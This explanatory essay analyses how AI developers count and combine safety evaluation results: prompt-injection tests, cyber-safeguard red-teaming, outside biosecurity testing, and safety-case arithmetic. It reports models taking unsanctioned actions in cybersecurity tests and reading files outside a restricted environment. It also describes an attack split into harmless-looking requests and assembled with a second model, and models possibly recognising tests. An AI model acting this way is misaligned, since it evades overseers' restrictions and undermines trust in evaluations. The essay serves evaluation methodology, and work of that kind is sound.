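*Prompt injection*, also called agent hijacking, is hiding instructions in something an AI agent will read. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports five tests of it. The first uses 1,804 attacks that the testing company Gray Swan selected from its public competitions. The next three use Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, and the last uses attacks on web-browsing agents.

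| Test | Scenarios | Tries per scenario | Single tries that worked | Scenarios broken at least once | The same, with extra protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition attacks | 37 | up to 15 | 0.1% | 1.0% (average chance) | – |
| Shade, coding | 40 | 200 | 9.26% | 31 | 18 |
| Stronger Shade, coding | 40 | 200 | 56.87% | 38 | 36 |
| Shade, computer use | 14 | 200 | 0.07% | 2 | 2 |
| Browser attacks | 110 | 10 | 2.64% | 10 | 0 |

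The extra protection consists of *probes* that look for injected instructions in what the agent reads. In the browser test, a second filter also checks the agent's actions.

Anthropic doesn't merge these results. It summarizes them by saying that Fable 5.1 matched or improved on its predecessor, Fable 5, in each test. A merged figure would be hard to interpret. The last three rows add up to 50 broken scenarios out of 164, or 30%, but that share depends heavily on how many scenarios each test happened to have.

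The two coding attackers are a better case for merging because they ran on the same 40 scenarios. The older one broke 31 and the stronger one 38, so together they broke between 38 and 40. The older attacker therefore adds at most two scenarios, or at most four with the probes on. The card doesn't show which scenarios each attacker broke, so we can't calculate the exact number. Anthropic plans to use the stronger attacker as its main coding test, which seems reasonable given how little the older one can add.

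Against the stronger attacker, the probes cut the share of successful tries from 56.87% to 12.80%, but the number of scenarios broken at least once in 200 tries fell only from 38 to 36. Anthropic argues that real attackers usually don't know the exact setup and risk detection each time they try. If so, the success rate after ten tries would be more useful than the rate after 200, but for Shade the card gives only the rates for one try and for 200. If tries on the same scenario were independent, the 12.80% average would imply a success rate of at most about 75% after ten tries. It could be much lower if a few easy scenarios account for most of the successes.

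Some of the counts are also small. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that in a computer-use test, attackers eventually broke through an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, and the current computer-use test has 14 scenarios. If the 14 were a random sample of possible scenarios, Fable 5.1's result of 2 out of 14 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 2% to 43%.

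### Whose failures are they?

Most of the failures in Fable 5.1's coding results came from an older model, which answers in its place when a filter flags a request as possibly involving hacking or dangerous biology. In the test with the stronger attacker, the older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered about 64% of requests. Every successful attack was among these, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

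The 38 broken scenarios are the right figure for a customer, who also gets the older model's answers. An engineer needs the breakdown by model, because retraining Fable 5.1 would not have fixed these failures. The 2,826 clean scenarios are weaker evidence about Fable 5.1 than they look, because the filter chose which requests the model received and may have sent the most dangerous ones elsewhere.

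Most of the attacks were also designed for other models. Gray Swan trained the first coding attacker against earlier Claude models, and the browser attacks came from tests of Claude Opus 4.7. Models targeted in Gray Swan's competitions tend to do worse on the resulting benchmark, because many of the attacks were tailored to them. Anthropic therefore reports the benchmark only for models that weren't targets. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but it doesn't show how Fable 5.1 would do against attacks tailored to it.

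Anthropic has since replaced the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successors on November 9. As before, the two names refer to one underlying model, and the Fable version has stricter safeguards.

### Averages, medians and at-least-once counts

Anthropic's September card uses more than one rule for repeated tries. To test whether the model would help with malicious programming, Anthropic ran 61 harmful requests ten times each and reported that the model refused 90.3% of the time. That leaves 59 of the 610 runs without a refusal. Those runs could have come from as few as six requests or as many as 59, so the share of requests that the model did not refuse at least once in ten tries could be anywhere from 10% to 97%.

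For a covert influence campaign on simulated social media, the card instead gives the median of eight attempts. A version of the model without its usual training to refuse scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 in two scenarios. These scores were within the range Anthropic associates with its higher level of concern, but Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive. The scores were so close to the maximum that the test could no longer distinguish levels of ability, and the targets were simulated users rather than people.

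A median is a reasonable way to describe how a typical campaign would go. But a reader who wants to compare the risks can't convert it into an at-least-once count without the results of the individual runs.

### An exploit that took two models

Anthropic used several methods to test the safeguards that stop Fable 5.1 from helping with cyberattacks.

| Method | Budget | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated attacker that can return to an earlier point | 400 calls to the model | about as robust as Fable 5 |
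| Testers from Trajectory Labs | about 74 hours and over 6,500 requests | 11 possible breaks, but no working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone |
| 10a Labs, automated and manual | over 6,700 prompts | nothing usable as a weapon |
| Gray Swan's Shade | not stated | no working exploit in 24 scenarios, and useful answers to 2 of 200 questions |

The budgets are in different units, so readers can't tell from the table which method was most efficient. Anthropic rates the severity of any method of getting past the safeguards instead of giving a total. It considers how much the method adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic concluded that no test had produced evidence of a critical-severity break.

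The number of failures among the 11 possible breaks depends heavily on how failure is defined. In one, the model had found and fixed a vulnerability, which Anthropic allows. In the other ten, the testers divided an attack into harmless-looking requests and never told the model their goal. Six of these produced no working exploit. In the other four, the testers got one with help from a second, weaker model, which in three cases assembled the exploit from material that Fable 5.1 had supplied.

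An assessor could defensibly report zero, four or ten failures. Anthropic stresses that every success depended on the second model, and expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable 5.1. An assessor could check this claim about how much Fable 5.1 added to the attack by giving similar testers the weaker model alone, with the same tasks and number of hours. Without that comparison, the four sessions are hard to dismiss, because a real attacker can also use two models.

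### What outside evaluators add

OpenAI divides its evidence in much the same way. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections for fixed attacks, attacks over several turns of conversation, and prompt injection. It also gives a heading each to the alignment tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and by the nonprofit Apollo Research. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the model's dangerous capabilities separately from the safeguards meant to contain them.

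An outside test of the newer model shows why safeguards need separate rows. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of three versions of the same underlying model. One had all its safeguards on, another had refusal training but no classifiers to detect dangerous biology, and the third had neither the training nor the classifiers.

SecureBio asked the model for help evading screening. The fully protected versions always refused, but an early version without the classifiers rarely did. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even with the classifiers off.

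If SecureBio had tested only the finished product, it would have found no failures before or after the repair. The classifiers caught everything, so the marginal contribution of the model's own refusals was zero on this test. Those refusals matter when someone gets past the classifiers, and before the repair they would have offered almost no protection. SecureBio also gives its timetable, which helps readers judge how thorough the work could have been. It got access on October 26, received updated versions on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13.

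How results are counted matters in government tests too. According to Forkast, a news site, the UK AI Security Institute ran 122 cybersecurity tests on seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the tests. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The same results could be reported as 19 actions, 8% of tests, or two models out of seven. To compare the models, a reader would also need to know how many tests each one was given.

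Anthropic acknowledges in its September card that external evaluators caught several recent incidents that its internal evaluations missed. One outside partner saw Fable 5.1 read files outside its restricted environment, and then discovered that Fable 5 had done the same. This describes the partner's marginal contribution in words, which is probably more useful than a percentage because the company can learn from it what kind of test to add.

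### Naming the gaps

The same card lists some coverage gaps. The automated behavioural audit has "relatively thin coverage" of situations with several AI agents and of very long tasks. Anthropic also had another model, Claude Mythos 5, compare a draft of the alignment section with internal discussions. According to its review, the draft was accurate, but the list of gaps omitted, among other things, thin coverage of certain rare but serious behaviours.

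Anthropic replied that some behaviours are too rare to measure with any practical number of tests, and that this is an inherent limitation of behavioural testing rather than a temporary gap. The calculations for clean results showed that it is right about the number of tests. But a permanent gap is at least as important to a reader as a temporary one, so it belongs on the list.

### From many results to one decision

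Somebody still has to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's November card, Mowshowitz (2026) describes the process as "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe." He thinks this usually leads to good decisions, but wants to know what result would have changed the decision.

The card's exercise on biological risk shows the difficulty. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants thought the task would have been impossible in the available 16 hours without the model. Yet no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The first two results suggest that the model helped a lot, and the third suggests that its help didn't lead to a workable plan. Anthropic decided that the model hadn't reached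 the higher threshold, and Mowshowitz agrees. If the next model's reports score 5, neither the company nor its critics will have a rule for deciding whether it has reached that threshold.

Assessments of automated AI research differ. Mowshowitz cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that AI is speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. In its September card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic had said that its internal measures showed no sustained doubling due to AI. METR's best estimate is just below a doubling, but the upper end of its range is well above it. A threshold is of limited use here unless the developer says in advance whether the best estimate or the upper end has to stay below it.

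### What the rules leave open

Anthropic's compliance framework is meant to satisfy California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European code of practice for general-purpose AI, but neither the act nor the code specifies how to combine evaluation results.

The California law, also known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, including the results and how far outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't set a minimum number of methods or attempts, or a scoring formula. A developer could meet this requirement with a best-of-portfolio figure, a list of results or a few paragraphs.

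The European code's safety and security chapter goes further on test quality. It names methods only as examples, so it doesn't prescribe a portfolio, but it does call for some open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour. It also requires evaluators to work as hard to bring out a model's abilities as realistic misusers would. This sensibly ties testing effort to the threat without setting a number of attempts.

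Signatories then estimate how likely and how severe each risk is. They can express the estimate in numbers or words, as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution, so two companies with identical results could submit assessments that look quite different. But each must also explain to the Commission's AI Office why it considers the risks acceptable, what safety margin it has allowed, and what would invalidate that justification. The last requirement may be more useful than a common formula, because the company has to state in advance which results would change its conclusion.

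### Safety cases

An explanation of that kind is close to a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Industries such as nuclear power and railways have used safety cases for decades. The main claim rests on smaller claims, and each of those rests on evidence and stated assumptions. A safety case can combine a proof, a red-teaming result and a review of the training data without converting them into a common unit, because each can support a different claim.

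How doubts combine depends on the argument's structure. If the conclusion needs five claims to be true and each has a 5% chance of being false, the total doubt can be as high as 25%. If several separate arguments, which engineers call *legs*, each support the same claim, the doubt should be smaller than for any one leg alone.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely" in the models it covers. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The argument uses four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experience with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the way these particular models were trained, and the alignment assessment. On their own, two of these make hidden misalignment "unlikely" and the other two make it "somewhat unlikely".

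### Why a second leg can add so little

Going from "unlikely" to "very unlikely" is justified only if the legs don't all fail for the same reason. Robin Bloomfield and Bev Littlewood examined this problem in 2003, treating a second leg much like a second program in a system that relies on voting. As with clean results from several methods, we can't simply multiply the doubts about the two legs:

P(both legs unsound) = P(first unsound) × P(second unsound, given that the first is)

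Suppose red-teamers and a behavioural audit both find nothing, and an assessor uses the two results as separate legs of the argument for a safety claim. Each leg relies on one assumption of its own, such as that the red-teamers tried the right kinds of attack, and one that both legs share, such as that the model doesn't behave better when it detects a test. Each assumption has a 5% chance of being false, and a leg is unsound if either of its assumptions is false. To be cautious, the assessor treats the safety claim as false if both legs are unsound.

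| Number of legs | Doubt with the common assumption | Doubt if the legs were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| 2 | 5.2% | 0.95% |
| 3 | 5.01% | 0.09% |
| 4 | 5.00% | 0.009% |

The second leg removes almost half of the doubt, and the third and fourth remove practically none of what remains. Adding more legs can't bring the doubt below 5%. At that point, an assessor should spend the money on testing the common assumption, or on a leg that doesn't rely on that assumption, such as a proof where one is possible.

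Anthropic's four legs may share assumptions of this kind. The *Risk Report* lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often, and be better at covert action, than the company believes. Either would weaken the alignment assessment, and probably also the lessons from earlier models, since those came partly from similar tests. Anthropic has already raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment once, from "very low" to "low", after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

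### When good news lowers confidence

In 2007 Littlewood and David Wright worked through an idealised two-legged argument in more detail. In one fairly plausible case, adding the second leg cut the doubt by two-thirds. But they also found cases in which an entirely favourable second leg lowered their confidence.

A faulty judge can produce the same effect. Suppose an assessor starts with even odds that a model is safe. An unsafe model fails on 1% of requests, and a safe one never fails. A working judge flags every failure and 0.1% of harmless responses, but there is a 1% chance that the judge is broken and flags nothing.

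The first leg is 300 requests with no flags, which raises the chance that the model is safe from 50% to 94%. The second leg is another 5,000 requests, again with no flags. Even on a perfectly safe model, a working judge should have raised about five false alarms by then, and the chance of it raising none is less than 1%. The most likely explanation is now that the judge is broken, in which case neither leg is evidence about the model's safety. The chance that the model is safe therefore falls to 60%.

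The assessor can easily resolve this by giving the judge a few responses known to be harmful. If the judge flags them, it isn't broken in this way, and the chance that the model is safe rises to almost 100%. If it doesn't, the assessor has to discard both clean results and score all 5,300 responses again with a different judge.
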